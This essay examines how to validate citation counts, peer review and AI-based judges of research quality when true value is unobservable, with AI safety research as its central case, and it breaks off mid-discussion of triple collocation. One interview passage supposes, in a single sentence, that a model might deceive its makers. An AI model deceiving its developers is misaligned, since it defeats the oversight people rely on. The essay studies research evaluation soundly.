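# How to validate measures of research quality when true value cannot be observed: the case of AI safety

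## What does it mean to measure research whose true value cannot be seen?

Research evaluation means judging how good or how useful a piece of research is. Universities do it when they hire, funders when they choose between applications, and some governments when they divide money among institutions. They rely mostly on peer review, in which other researchers judge the work before or after publication, and on citation metrics, which are scores computed from how often later work cites it. Both stand in for research quality, which cannot be observed directly. *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022) calls this the fundamental problem of the field.

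The value of AI safety research, meaning research intended to reduce harm from AI systems, is especially hard to observe. Its main intended benefit is a lower chance of disaster, and disasters that don't happen can't be counted. Two papers from alignment research, the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, illustrate the problem.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents without writing down a goal. People with no special expertise compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A program learned a goal from those choices, and the agent then trained on it. The method worked for Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on about 0.1% of what the agent did. AI companies later used it to make chatbots follow instructions, and other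 researchers have cited the paper thousands of times.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains no experiments. It examines when a trained model might become an optimiser, a system that searches for ways to reach some objective, and whether that objective would match the one it was trained on. The paper has far fewer citations. But when users of LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment work appears, voted on the best posts of 2019, the most established voters ranked its introduction second out of 116. Standing on a forum is not a research credential, but these voters follow the subject closely.

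Nobody knows which paper lowered the risk from AI by more, and no fact available today would settle it. The forum vote did not include the 2017 paper, so it did not compare the two. Learning from preferences made models easier to steer but also easier to sell, so people still dispute its net effect. The 2019 paper describes a failure that may never matter in practice, or may matter more than any other.

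### Quality is not value

Research is hard to measure partly because "good research" can refer to several properties, and a paper can have some without the others. Soundness is whether the methods and reasoning support the conclusions. Originality is whether the work contains anything new. Scholarly influence is how much other researchers use it. True value is how much better the research makes the world, which in AI safety mainly means how much it reduces risk. Research quality, which reviewers try to judge, combines merits such as soundness, originality and importance. It is related to true value but is not the same.

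Influential but unsound papers are easy to find. Traag notes that researchers have kept citing papers after journals retracted them, apparently without knowing about the retractions. One study documented this for the work of Scott Reuben, an anaesthetist who fabricated data. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, report other researchers' complaint that citations are often higher for "exaggerated or invalid results". Influence can also differ from originality, since larger teams tend to write papers that are less disruptive but receive more citations.

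The true value of research can differ from its correctness, originality and citation count. A careful repeat of somebody else's experiment has almost no originality, but it could be worth more than the original if a company was about to rely on a wrong result. A correct, original and much-cited theorem about a kind of AI that nobody ever builds may do nothing for safety. A company's internal test that stops a dangerous release could matter enormously but have no citations because the company never published it.

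### What else moves the number

Evaluators cannot see quality, so they use an indicator. Traag defines an indicator of something as any variable that the thing causally affects. If better articles draw more citations, directly or indirectly, then citations are an indicator of quality. Usually some other factor affects citations too. If that factor has nothing to do with quality, citations are a biased indicator. Traag's example is the author's affiliation. If a famous university attracts citations regardless of an article's merit, the citation count partly reflects the university's fame.

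Citations qualify as an indicator under this definition even if the arrow from Q to C is very weak, so we learn little about how far to trust a measure from calling it an indicator. Other factors often have a strong effect on citations. The clearest evidence comes from a three-month period when the *New York Times* did not appear but its editors went on selecting scientific papers to cover. Researchers could use the papers selected in that period, which the public never read about, as a comparison group. They found that coverage in the newspaper raised a paper's citations by 73%, though it did not make the research any sounder. Other researchers found that when identical articles were published in two journals, the copy in the more highly cited journal drew more citations. The number of co-authors and whether the results are positive also affect citations, according to Gallo and Glisson.

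We cannot simply subtract the other influences on citations to isolate quality, because different combinations of factors can produce the same citation rate. Traag models the rate at which an article attracts citations as a product of factors, including the author's reputation, the journal's prestige, novelty and rigour. A rate of 12 could be a quality factor of 3 times a prestige factor of 4, or 2 times 6. To separate them, an analyst needs a moment when one factor changes and the others stay the same. Traag used the moment when a preprint is published in a journal. The text is much the same before and after, so a jump in the citation rate is plausibly due to the journal, and he did find such an effect. Nobody has an equivalent method for quality, because it does not change at a known date.

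Bibliometricians instead normalise citations by dividing an article's count by the average for its field and year, on the assumption that neither field nor year is related to quality. This is hard to do for AI safety. At the conferences it covered, *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). An article published just before that growth and one published in the middle of it had very different numbers of potential citers. Dividing by a field average would help, but someone first has to decide whether the field is alignment, AI safety or machine learning as a whole, and the choice changes the score.

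In Traag's diagram, quality causes citations, and an article has that quality on the day it appears. Its true value comes later, and a disaster averted in 2035 cannot cause citations in 2026. Citation counts can therefore indicate true value only if quality leads to citations and the same quality later makes the world safer. Evidence that quality leads to citations is not evidence that it makes the world safer.

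### The bathroom scale

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy has perfect reliability, which is how far repeated or independent measurements give the same result. It lacks validity, which is how far a measurement tracks what it is meant to track. Validity depends on the purpose, however, and the same scale could still show whether you had gained weight since last month. If another scale's readings varied at random by three kilograms, averaging many of them would fix the problem, but averaging would not remove the first scale's constant error.

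Peer reviewers of the same work generally agree poorly. Traag cites a study of grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health in which even modest reliability would have required as many as 12 reviewers. He sees some benefit in this disagreement, because reviewers who notice different problems help an author more than reviewers who repeat each other. Using 12 reviewers would give a funder a steadier score, but it would not correct a bias that all 12 share, such as being too impressed by a famous laboratory.

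We can check the heavy scale by putting a certified 20-kilogram weight on it and reading off the error. The weight is the criterion, the standard for checking an indicator. Gallo and Glisson describe the equivalent test for grant review, which compares reviewers' scores for proposals with what came of the projects. Of the 48 studies they found that had tried something like this, 69% measured the outcome by publications and citations. That invites a charge of circularity, because other researchers check citations against peer review, and nobody has an independent standard for checking either.

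### Why AI safety is a hard case

Most fields have a partial substitute for observing the true value of research. A medical researcher, for example, can compare deaths in treated and untreated groups. The catastrophes that most worry AI safety researchers might happen once or never, and with only one world to observe, there is no comparison group.

A hypothetical example shows how little evidence that one observation would provide. Suppose a paper cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10% to 9.9%, which would make it one of the most valuable papers ever written. The chance of a safe century would be 90.1% if the paper worked and 90.0% if it did nothing. A safe century would therefore favour the view that the paper worked by a factor of only about 1.001, which is practically no evidence. A catastrophe would be only slightly more informative, with a factor of 0.99, and might leave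 nobody alive to assess the paper.

The value is also counterfactual, meaning it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. If another group was six months from the same idea, the paper only made the idea available six months sooner, however important the idea was. Knowing that would require knowing what the other group would have done.

Safety research may also have negative value. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. McLean asked them which research would most reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, and whether it could backfire, for instance by speeding up the development of more powerful AI. Many took issue with the question because all useful safety research can in principle do that. Ajeya Cotra,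 then at the funder Open Philanthropy, objected to work that adds raw power without adding understanding or control. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, said of the whole safety community that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, though worry about safety played a part in the founding of all three. Citation counts cannot show such harm because they cannot go below zero, and a safety paper gains one citation whether it is used to build a stronger model or to catch a dangerous one.

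The usual counts also miss much of the work. Two of McLean's respondents pointed out that a large share of safety research appears only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. Posting there is quick, but the work gets less review. *An alignment journal* (2026), a plan for a new publication, reports that research is scattered across journals, conferences, workshops, preprints and forums, and that informal work often gets no deep expert review unless it is very popular.

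*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. The search started from about 350 known papers and added others that cited at least three of them, so the database under-represents blog posts and other work outside the preprint system, as the author acknowledges. In the comments, a former member of an interpretability team that publishes on its own website mentioned that the preprint copies of the team's papers have roughly zero citations. Anyone who relied on those citation counts would conclude that hardly anyone had used the work.

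The experts who judge AI safety research may not be independent of one another or of the companies involved. In 2025 organisations devoted to AI safety employed perhaps 600 people in technical work, not counting academics who do such work without the label. Many of the best-informed work for the companies whose products are at issue. Three of McLean's respondents thought the field too close to those companies, and he adds that some researchers face contractual limits, in some cases for life, on what they may say about a former employer. Four respondents complained of too little independent thinking. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people defer to others "when they don't even realize they're deferring". The interviews also reflect how small the field is. McLean worked for the organisation that Gleave co-founded, Cotra's employer was the field's largest philanthropic funder,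 and Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, was another of the 17 interviewees. None of this makes their opinions wrong, but when several of them make the same mistake, they may have made it for the same reason.

### What would have to be true for a paper to be good

In the same interviews, respondents differed on how the AI safety community might succeed, which is a more basic problem for anyone who wants to rate this research. McLean asked them to imagine that the community had prevented an existential catastrophe, and to say what it had done. Eight named technical solutions, most often thorough safety tests for the most advanced models. Seven named regulation, and two others said they were not enthusiastic about it. Six thought the community would contribute by spreading safety habits among AI developers, and four wanted a better basic science of AI. Three wanted development to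 slow down, and one opposed this.

These interviews with seventeen people are enough to show that experienced researchers hold incompatible opinions, but not how common each opinion is. McLean warns that six people raising a view does not mean the other eleven reject it, and he chose the sample partly for its diversity. Nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an old and influential safety organisation that several respondents criticised. The interviews also predate the AI models of the past two years.

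The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer what happens inside a neural network. Six respondents favoured it and two spoke against it. Hubinger considered it the only way to rule out completely that a model is deceiving its makers. Cotra wanted relatively more effort on black box evaluations, which test a model through its outward behaviour. She thought those might deliver up to 85% of what is needed, while interpretability could deliver 100%, but only after breakthroughs for which there was probably no time. The two could agree that an interpretability paper is sound and original and still disagree about its worth. Reading it more carefully would not resolve this, because they disagree about how much time is left.

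In other cases, people disagree about whether the same work helps or harms safety. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme inequality, which she put at around 5%, so she favoured openly released models that anyone can run. Another respondent saw the misuse of such models as the existential threat. Belrose would therefore count work that makes open models better as a contribution to safety, while the other respondent would count it as a danger.

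Even the opening comparison depends on this. Nine of the 17 thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract argument, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected theory-only projects to keep disappointing. Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical work because there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, but he said the best work now is all empirical. On his view, a theoretical paper could be the right thing to write in 2019 and the wrong thing a few years later, even if it was just as sound and original. These judges are all trying to estimate how much research reduces risk, but each has to rely on a personal theory of how things go wrong, and nobody can yet check which theory is right.

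People who want to judge the research anyway have proposed three reference points to use in place of its true value. The first is later reassessment, in which people who know how the work turned out judge it again after some years. The second is forecasting, in which forecasters put probabilities on a later verdict now and are scored when it arrives. The third is agreement among judges who have not influenced each other. This approach treats whatever their ratings have in common as evidence of real value, on the assumption that their mistakes have no common cause.

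## Why is it circular to check citations against peer review?

All three proposals would replace an older and simpler check, which is to see whether the papers that researchers cite most are also the papers that experts rate highest. Researchers summarise the match as a correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. A high correlation looks like good news for citations. The trouble is easier to see when the reasoning is set out in premises:

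1. To validate an indicator, researchers correlate it with a criterion.
2. The correlation shows that the indicator is valid only if somebody has already validated the criterion.
3. Nobody has validated peer review as a measure of what research is worth.
4. Researchers who try to validate peer review often use citations as the criterion.

Checking citations against peer review therefore assumes that peer review is valid, and using citations to validate peer review then relies on that same assumption. The third premise is only that nobody has tested peer review against the true value of research, so it does not imply that peer review is bad.

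Hug and Aeschbach (2020) make this argument in an endnote to *Criteria for assessing grant applications*. They take the second premise from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests. For the third, they write that "neither peer review ratings nor bibliometric indicators fulfill this requirement". Gallo and Glisson counted tests of grant review and found that most used publications and citations as the outcome, which supports the fourth premise.

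In *Validating Research Performance Metrics Against Peer Rankings* (2008), Harnad warned that checking one unvalidated metric against another is no better than checking peer review against peer review: "Circularity has to be eliminated on both sides." He proposed testing many metrics together, field by field, against the panel rankings in the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, a national review of university research. The candidates he listed in *Open Access Scientometrics and the UK Research Assessment Exercise* (2007) included citations, downloads, earlier funding and student numbers. Multiple regression, a statistical method, would weight each metric by how much it helped to predict the panels' rankings.

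This is a sensible way to predict panels' judgements, but the weights reflect whatever influences the panels. If panels favour well-funded departments regardless of the quality of their work, earlier funding gets a large weight and the prediction improves. Harnad called expert evaluation "the natural criterion" for metrics. Yet *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (Bornmann, 2014) quotes the same Harnad article as saying that peer review has to be "evaluated objectively (i.e., via metrics)". If so, metrics would be tested against peer review, and peer review against metrics.

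### One correlation, five explanations

Some simple arithmetic shows how little a correlation between two unvalidated measures can settle. Put every paper's peer-review score and citation score on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Do the same for true value, pretending for a moment that somebody can see it. Now suppose that each score is partly value and partly other things:

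peer score = a × value + other influences

citation score = b × value + different influences

On this scale, a correlation is the average, over all papers, of one score multiplied by the other. If the other influences are unrelated to value and to each other, every term containing them averages to zero when we multiply the two lines together. That leaves a × b times the average of value squared, which is 1 on this scale. The correlation between the two measures is therefore a × b, where a is the correlation of peer review with value and b is the correlation of citations with value. The same calculation works for any other single cause the two measures share.

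Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.49. Here are five ways to get it.

| What lies behind the scores | Peer review with value | Citations with value | Peer review with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value drives both (0.7 × 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Only prestige drives both (0.7 × 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Reviewers track value almost perfectly, citations weakly (0.98 × 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
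| Citations track value almost perfectly, reviewers weakly (0.5 × 0.98) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Reviewers and citers both favour harmful work (−0.7 × −0.7) | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.49 |

In the second row, prestige is the fame of the authors, their university or the journal, which has nothing to do with value. A funder should listen to the panel in the third row and count citations in the fourth, but would see the same data in both. The last row may be only a curiosity in most fields, but it is a real possibility in AI safety, because some researchers think that admired work has sped up the development of dangerous systems. If reviewers and citers both reward the features that make work have this effect, the two measures will agree, but both will favor harmful work.

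A bigger sample would not help. With a million papers we would know the 0.49 very precisely, and all five rows would still fit.

If either citations or peer review were pure noise, the correlation between them would be close to zero, not 0.49. If each correlated 0.9 with value, they would have to correlate at least 0.62 with each other, so they cannot both be that good. But a correlation of 0.49 does not guarantee that either one measures value at all. Even if we knew that peer review correlated 0.7 with value, the correlation of citations with value could be anything from −0.28 to 0.97. If peer review correlated 0.9 with value, the range would still be 0.06 to 0.82.

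Reviewers' ratings and citations can agree because both respond to a paper's quality, because both respond to prestige, or because one affects the other. Reviewers may know how often a paper has been cited, and a public recommendation brings readers who may cite it. A correlation between ratings and citations doesn't separate these causes. Quality also affects a paper's true value, but true value doesn't itself affect ratings or citations, so we can't tell from them how strong quality's effect on value is, or even whether it is positive. In the table, "Value drives both" is shorthand for the case in which the features that will later make a paper valuable are also what reviewers and citers respond to.

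### Biologists' ratings, used in both directions

*The validation of (advanced) bibliometric indicators through peer assessments* (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2012) compared seven citation measures with ratings from Faculty of 1000 (F1000). Several thousand leading biologists and doctors picked out recent papers for this service and graded them "Recommended", "Must read" or "Exceptional". Bornmann and Leydesdorff started with 5,204 cell biology and immunology papers from 2008, all with at least one German address, and found F1000 scores for 125 of them.

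Of the seven measures, a paper's percentile, its citation rank among papers from the same field and year, best predicted F1000 scores. It accounted for 20% of the variation in those scores, a correlation of about 0.45. The worst measure, which compared a paper's citations with the average for its own journal, accounted for 1%. This contrast suggests that raters and citers agreed mainly about which journals had the good papers and hardly at all about which papers within a journal were better. Perhaps journals sort papers well by quality, or perhaps the name of the journal impressed both raters and citers.

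For anyone who wants to match F1000's raters, this study is a reason to choose percentiles over the other six measures, at least in these two fields. It is weak evidence about ordinary papers, because somebody had already singled out all 125 papers in the sample, and their average percentile was 89. The F1000 score also rose with each extra person who recommended a paper, so it partly measured attention, as a citation count does. Bornmann and Leydesdorff thought that explaining 20% of the variation was a good result, because citations reflect only impact, which is one of three aspects of quality alongside importance and accuracy, and so could explain a third of the variation at most. But that ceiling holds only if raters weigh the three aspects equally and the aspects are unrelated, and they tested neither assumption. They also acknowledged that the direction of causation was unclear.

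Two years later Bornmann reversed the 2012 test, which had used the ratings to judge citations. He took around 100,000 papers with F1000 ratings and used citations to judge the raters. Of the papers with the lowest grade, about 40% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 60% for the middle grade and 73% for the top grade. He counted this in favour of the ratings.

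Bornmann tested for "convergent validity", which means that two indicators of the same thing agree, without treating either as the standard for the other. This is a more modest claim than saying that one measure validates the other, but agreement caused by prestige still looks the same as agreement caused by quality. He could partly test for prestige by controlling for the journal's impact factor, the average citation rate of its recent papers. The gap between the lowest and highest grades then shrank from 33 percentage points to about 12. Prestige may not account for all of that drop, because better papers probably do get into better journals, in which case controlling for the journal also removes some of the effect of quality.

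The ratings were unreliable too. Among the 14,476 papers with exactly two ratings, the raters gave the same grade 51% of the time. Given how often they used each grade, they would have agreed about 43% of the time by chance. At that reliability, even a perfect measure of quality could have a correlation of at most about 0.46 with a single rating. The correlation of 0.25 that Bornmann got by pooling earlier studies looks less weak compared with that maximum, though any of the causes in the diagram could still explain it.

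### 87,739 articles in 34 fields

*In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) uses far better data. The team had temporary access to provisional scores from the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the successor to the exercise that Harnad wanted to use. The framework's results direct about £2 billion of funding a year. Two assessors scored each article for "originality, significance and rigour" and agreed on a grade, which the panel then discussed. The published scale runs from 1* (recognised nationally) to 4* (world-leading).

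Thelwall and colleagues compared citation counts with panel scores for 87,739 articles from 2014 to 2018. They took the logarithm of each citation count, so that a few very highly cited articles would not dominate, and divided the result by the average for the field and year. The correlation with panel scores was positive in all 34 fields, ranging from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry, also high in physics, biology and medicine, and weakest in the arts and humanities. In every field, at least one of the 25 most cited articles did not get the top grade.

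More cited chemistry articles are more likely to have high panel scores, though there are plenty of exceptions. The 25 most cited articles show that a field's most cited work is not necessarily the work its panel thinks best. If we take a correlation as weak as 0.02 at face value, citations and panel scores cannot both correlate with quality above about 0.71 in that field, so at least one of them is a mediocre measure there. We can't conclude anything as definite about quality from a high correlation.

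Thelwall and colleagues conclude that citations are associated with research quality in every field. They measure quality by panel scores, which again relies on the third premise. They acknowledge several reasons why the scores are imperfect. Each assessor had about 370 outputs to score in roughly a year. Nobody on the panel that covered library and information science was an expert in citation analysis, their own speciality. In 11 of the 34 panels, assessors who disagreed could look at citation data, so the scores in those fields may partly reflect the citations they are being used to check.

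The grade definitions also mix the two. In the social sciences, one sign of 4* work was being "a primary or essential point of reference", while 1* work was unlikely to have more than a minor influence. An assessor who applied these definitions faithfully would be estimating something close to citations, so part of the correlation in those fields may come from how the definitions were worded.

### A cheaper panel

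Some people who compare citations with peer review want a cheaper way to get roughly the same answers as a review panel, and don't care about true value. The UK exercise in 2014 cost an estimated £240 million to administer. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) records that Charles Oppenheim called citation counting a "simpler and cheaper alternative" in 1995. Harnad had the same aim in *Validating Multiple Metrics As Substitutes for Expert Evaluation of Research Performance*, where he hoped that metrics could "pinch-hit for experts" in later exercises, though he would have kept peer review for new papers and proposals.

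The circularity is harmless if citations are only meant to replace the panel. The panel's verdict is then the target, so a correlation with it is the right evidence, and nobody has to show that the verdict tracks anything else. This correlation is much higher for universities than for single articles. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, compared each university's share of 4* work with its share of highly cited work, and in most fields the correlation was close to 0.8 or above. Averaging over many articles cancels one-off accidents but not a shared bias such as a department's fame. The higher correlation therefore strengthens the case for replacing the panel without making the panel's verdicts more credible.

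In *Like-for-like bibliometric substitutes for peer review*, Rodríguez Navarro and Brito (2019) looked for a citation percentile that could replace the 4* grade without universities having to submit anything. They chose the percentile that made the citation and peer review figures match on average across universities. The average match was therefore built in, and only the scatter of individual universities around it tested the idea. They judged that the substitution was possible in many areas but needed more research, and admitted that validating an indicator "requires a standard of comparison that is unclear".

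Traag points out that an indicator may be valid until somebody uses it, because its use changes what people do. If money follows citations, academics will find ways to be cited, and only a new panel could show how far citation counts had drifted from reviewers' judgements. The case for using citations as a substitute for a panel hardly applies to AI safety, since no national panel grades the field's papers. The people who fund the field or work in it also want to know which research reduces risk, and a substitute, however cheap, would only predict what a panel would have decided.

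### Experts as the definition of quality

A second way to avoid the circularity is to say that expert judgment needs no validation, because "good research" means research that competent researchers judge to be good. A jury's verdict makes a defendant legally guilty, so there is no separate fact of legal guilt to check it against, and perhaps expert judgment settles research quality in the same way. Many academics seem to hold something like this view. *A scientists' view of scientometrics* (2017) reports that a common theme in a UK national review was that peer review should remain the "gold standard".

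Defining quality as expert opinion is respectable, but the definition has to specify which experts. Two of F1000's raters, chosen for their eminence, agreed only slightly more often than chance. If each rater's opinion defined quality, most papers would have several different levels of quality at once. The definition would have to refer to some larger or better-informed group. It would then be an open question whether two assessors with 370 papers each come close to that group's opinion, so their judgments would still need validation.

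Hug and Aeschbach suggest content validation as a more promising approach. Researchers would ask whether reviewers use the right criteria, rather than correlate their scores with a second measure. For example, a driving examiner who marked people on the colour of their car would be using the wrong criterion, even if the marks correlated with another measure. Hug and Aeschbach gathered 12 studies of the criteria that reviewers apply to grant applications, most of them in medicine and health. They identified 15 criteria, including originality, rigour, relevance and feasibility. Only originality appeared in all 12 studies. Reviewers also considered applicants' reputations and personalities.

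Content validation avoids the circularity because it doesn't use citations. It could show that reviewers consider the right things, but not that they judge them correctly. For example, a reviewer of an alignment paper may rightly ask whether the method will still work on a much more capable system, and get the answer wrong.

Even if we define quality as what peer reviewers judge it to be, we can't define true value that way. A jury decides whether a defendant is legally guilty, but it can still be wrong about whether he did it. Similarly, research that lowers the chance of a catastrophe does so whether or not anyone admires it.

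### The thermometer

Thermometry faced a similar circularity and escaped it. Makers of early thermometers marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the distance between them evenly. Thermometers filled with different liquids then gave different readings between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26, according to figures reproduced in NYU course notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*. Finding out which liquid expanded evenly with temperature required a thermometer that was already accurate. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes the same problem for gases.

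Chang's response to this kind of circularity is epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast summarises as starting from an imperfect position and using what you find out to correct it. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same kind agree with each other when built differently. Mercury thermometers made from different glass disagreed at high temperatures, and air thermometers did better. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines and worked out how far real gas thermometers departed from that ideal. His corrections relied on measurements made with ordinary thermometers, so the process was still circular, but the disagreements got smaller.

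The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring the expansion of air. The NYU notes quote Chang's verdict that each rival standard was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own", and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. That agreement gave some reason to trust them because a cooling object and an expanding gas have no obvious fault in common.

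Citations and peer review can agree for reasons other than a paper's quality, because reviewers and the people who cite it both see who wrote it and where it appeared. An alcohol thermometer, by contrast, is not affected by the reading on a mercury one. Thermometers could also be checked against fixed points such as the melting point of ice, which anyone could reproduce, whereas no paper has a value that everyone already knows. A fabricated study might mark the bottom of a scale of soundness, but it is hard to think of a paper that would mark the top, or of any fixed point for reduction in risk. Regnault could also heat the same bath twice, but nobody can rerun the years since 2017 without the technique of learning from human preferences to see what difference it made.

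Thomson also had a theory linking temperature to the behaviour of engines and gases, so a bad temperature scale would lead to failed predictions elsewhere. There is no comparable theory for predicting what else should be true if one alignment paper is worth twice as much as another. The closest equivalents are researchers' personal theories of how AI could go wrong, and researchers disagree about those.

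*Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) adds that the meaning of quality of life, which health researchers try to measure, cannot be standardised the way the meaning of temperature can. AI safety falls somewhere between the two. "Reduction in risk" has a fairly definite meaning, but the features that reviewers take as signs of it change with the technology and with their opinions.

Imperfect measures may still correct some of each other's faults. For example, when researchers find that people go on citing retracted papers, they are using retractions to expose a fault in citation counts. This kind of correction needs some outside fact, such as a failed replication, and there are fewer such facts when more of a paper's value lies in the future.

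### AI judges trained on the same signals

Builders of AI systems that judge research need many examples labelled with the right answers, and they have turned to the measures already in use. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models on 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time. The models were given their titles, abstracts and dates, asked which paper had more citations, and rewarded for correct answers.

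Tong and colleagues then tested the judge on 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, treating the paper that reviewers had scored higher as the right answer. Their best model chose correctly in 88.5% of pairs, up from 76.8% before training. They say the judgment it learned from citations "transfers" to peer review, and they take this and similar results as evidence that AI can learn scientific taste.

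The ICLR test was easier than it sounds. Tong and colleagues drew the pairs from the top and bottom 10% of papers by score, after dropping those on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least sure. The typical gap was 6.1 points on a scale of 1 to 10. More seriously, success on peer review can't show that the model learned quality rather than whatever reviewers and citers both like. Tong and colleagues also tested the model on Altmetric scores, which count mentions in news and social media, and it got 86.3% of those pairs right. They note that these scores measure attention, not quality. The two sets of pairs are not strictly comparable, but a model that predicts publicity about as well as it predicts reviewers' scores may have learned what makes a paper appealing.

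Tong and colleagues checked some simple versions of this worry. The gains from training held up when the two papers shared an author and when they covered closely similar topics, so the model probably relies on more than famous names or fashionable subjects. Tong and colleagues accept that these checks cannot remove every bias in citations. They also make a narrower claim than their title suggests, because they define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect to receive. The model predicts impact well under that definition, and the reasoning is not circular. It becomes circular when a reader takes "taste" to mean an eye for valuable research.

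Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose research ideas that the first would favour. Three other language models compared its ideas with those of an untrained version, and picked the trained model's idea for 81.5% of the papers it started from. The researchers had asked these three models which idea would have more citations, and justified relying on them by showing that their majority vote usually picked the more cited of two real papers. They therefore used citations to train the model, to test it and to validate the test. They acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, which is a limitation.

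Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to Tong and colleagues' use of citations, which take years to build up and depend on journal prestige and the authors' networks. They instead trained models on journal decisions to predict which of four tiers of journal had published an article, given a short pitch containing only its question and theory. The best model in each of eight social sciences was right between 55.0% and 85.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

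But journals decide what to publish largely by peer review, and somebody has to rank the journals. In seven of the eight fields, experts proposed the tiers and the researchers checked them against citation metrics and established lists of good journals, then consulted more experts where the two conflicted. The tiers in those fields therefore depend partly on citations. Gong and colleagues call the tier a proxy for an article's quality, not a measure of its true quality.

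In management, they also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the same pitches. The experts' majority vote matched the journal tier 41.6% of the time, and the best single model matched it 59.2% of the time. The model may be the better judge of ideas, or the experts may have judged the ideas well while the journals chose the articles for their methods and results, which the pitches left out. Because the journal tier is the answer key, disagreeing with the journals counts as an error even when the journals were wrong.

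A smaller benchmark of research taste in AI has the same kind of answer key. Its builders ranked 38 papers on language model training by how fast each collected citations in its first 15 months. The leading models of late 2025 did badly at predicting that order from a description of each paper's approach. The builders concluded that these models lacked superhuman taste, though they also called citation speed a flawed measure. The result shows only that the models failed to predict citations, and a researcher with excellent judgment about safety might have failed too.

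### No such comparison for alignment

Nobody appears to have published even the circular comparison for alignment research, which would correlate expert ratings of alignment papers with their citations. The UK exercise has no panel for AI safety, F1000 covered biology and medicine, and the ICLR pairs come from machine learning as a whole. The forum vote on 2019 posts is a kind of expert rating, but it covered only one site, and many of the posts were never papers.

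The study would be cheap to run, and a correlation near zero would show that citations and expert ratings cannot both be good measures of alignment work. A high correlation would be harder to interpret than in chemistry, because alignment is a small field and many of the people qualified to rate its papers also write and cite them.

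## Can several imperfect measures together reveal the hidden value?

Citations and one set of ratings give us a single correlation, which is consistent with almost any account of how well either one tracks value. If we add a third measure, and all three have unrelated errors, we can work out how closely each one tracks value even though we can't observe value directly.

The simplest way to do this is the one-factor model. It has a single latent variable, which is a quantity that nobody observes but that we assume causes the observed scores. Here the latent variable is value. On the same standard scale as before, each measure is

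score = λ × value + error

The loading, λ (lambda), is the measure's correlation with value, like a and b in the earlier equations. The error is everything else that affects the score.

As in the two-measure case, the correlation r between any two measures is the product of their loadings if the errors are unrelated to value and to each other. Two measures give one equation for two unknowns, but three measures give three equations for three:

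r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

r₁₃ = λ₁ × λ₃

r₂₃ = λ₂ × λ₃

Multiply the top two, divide by the bottom one, and λ₂ and λ₃ cancel out:

λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

Everything on the right-hand side comes from the data.

### Winds, clocks and patients

Geophysicists call the same formula triple collocation. McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues (2014), in *Extended triple collocation*, applied it to winds at sea, which buoys, satellites and a weather forecasting model all measure imperfectly. They had between about 32,000 and 77,000 occasions on which all three gave a reading for the same place and time. They found that one satellite product correlated at about 0.985 with the true east–west wind, although nobody knew the true wind on any of those occasions. The best atomic clocks pose a similar problem because they can only be compared with other clocks. *The three-cornered hat method for estimating error variances*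 (2021) describes a technique that clock researchers devised for this problem and atmospheric scientists later adopted.

The formula doesn't determine the sign of the loadings, because three negative loadings would produce the same correlations as three positive ones. McColl and colleagues note that a measuring system will almost always correlate positively with the truth, but this assumption is safer for a buoy than for a measure of AI safety research.

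All of this depends on the errors being independent, which geophysicists worry about a good deal. Two instruments may both pick up small-scale variation that a third misses, which makes them agree for a reason the formula doesn't account for. McColl and colleagues could subtract an estimate of this shared error because physicists know something about how winds vary over short and long distances. Even then, their estimates for the buoys changed slightly depending on which satellite product was in the trio, by more than chance could explain. Those estimates should have been the same each time, so some assumption was probably wrong.

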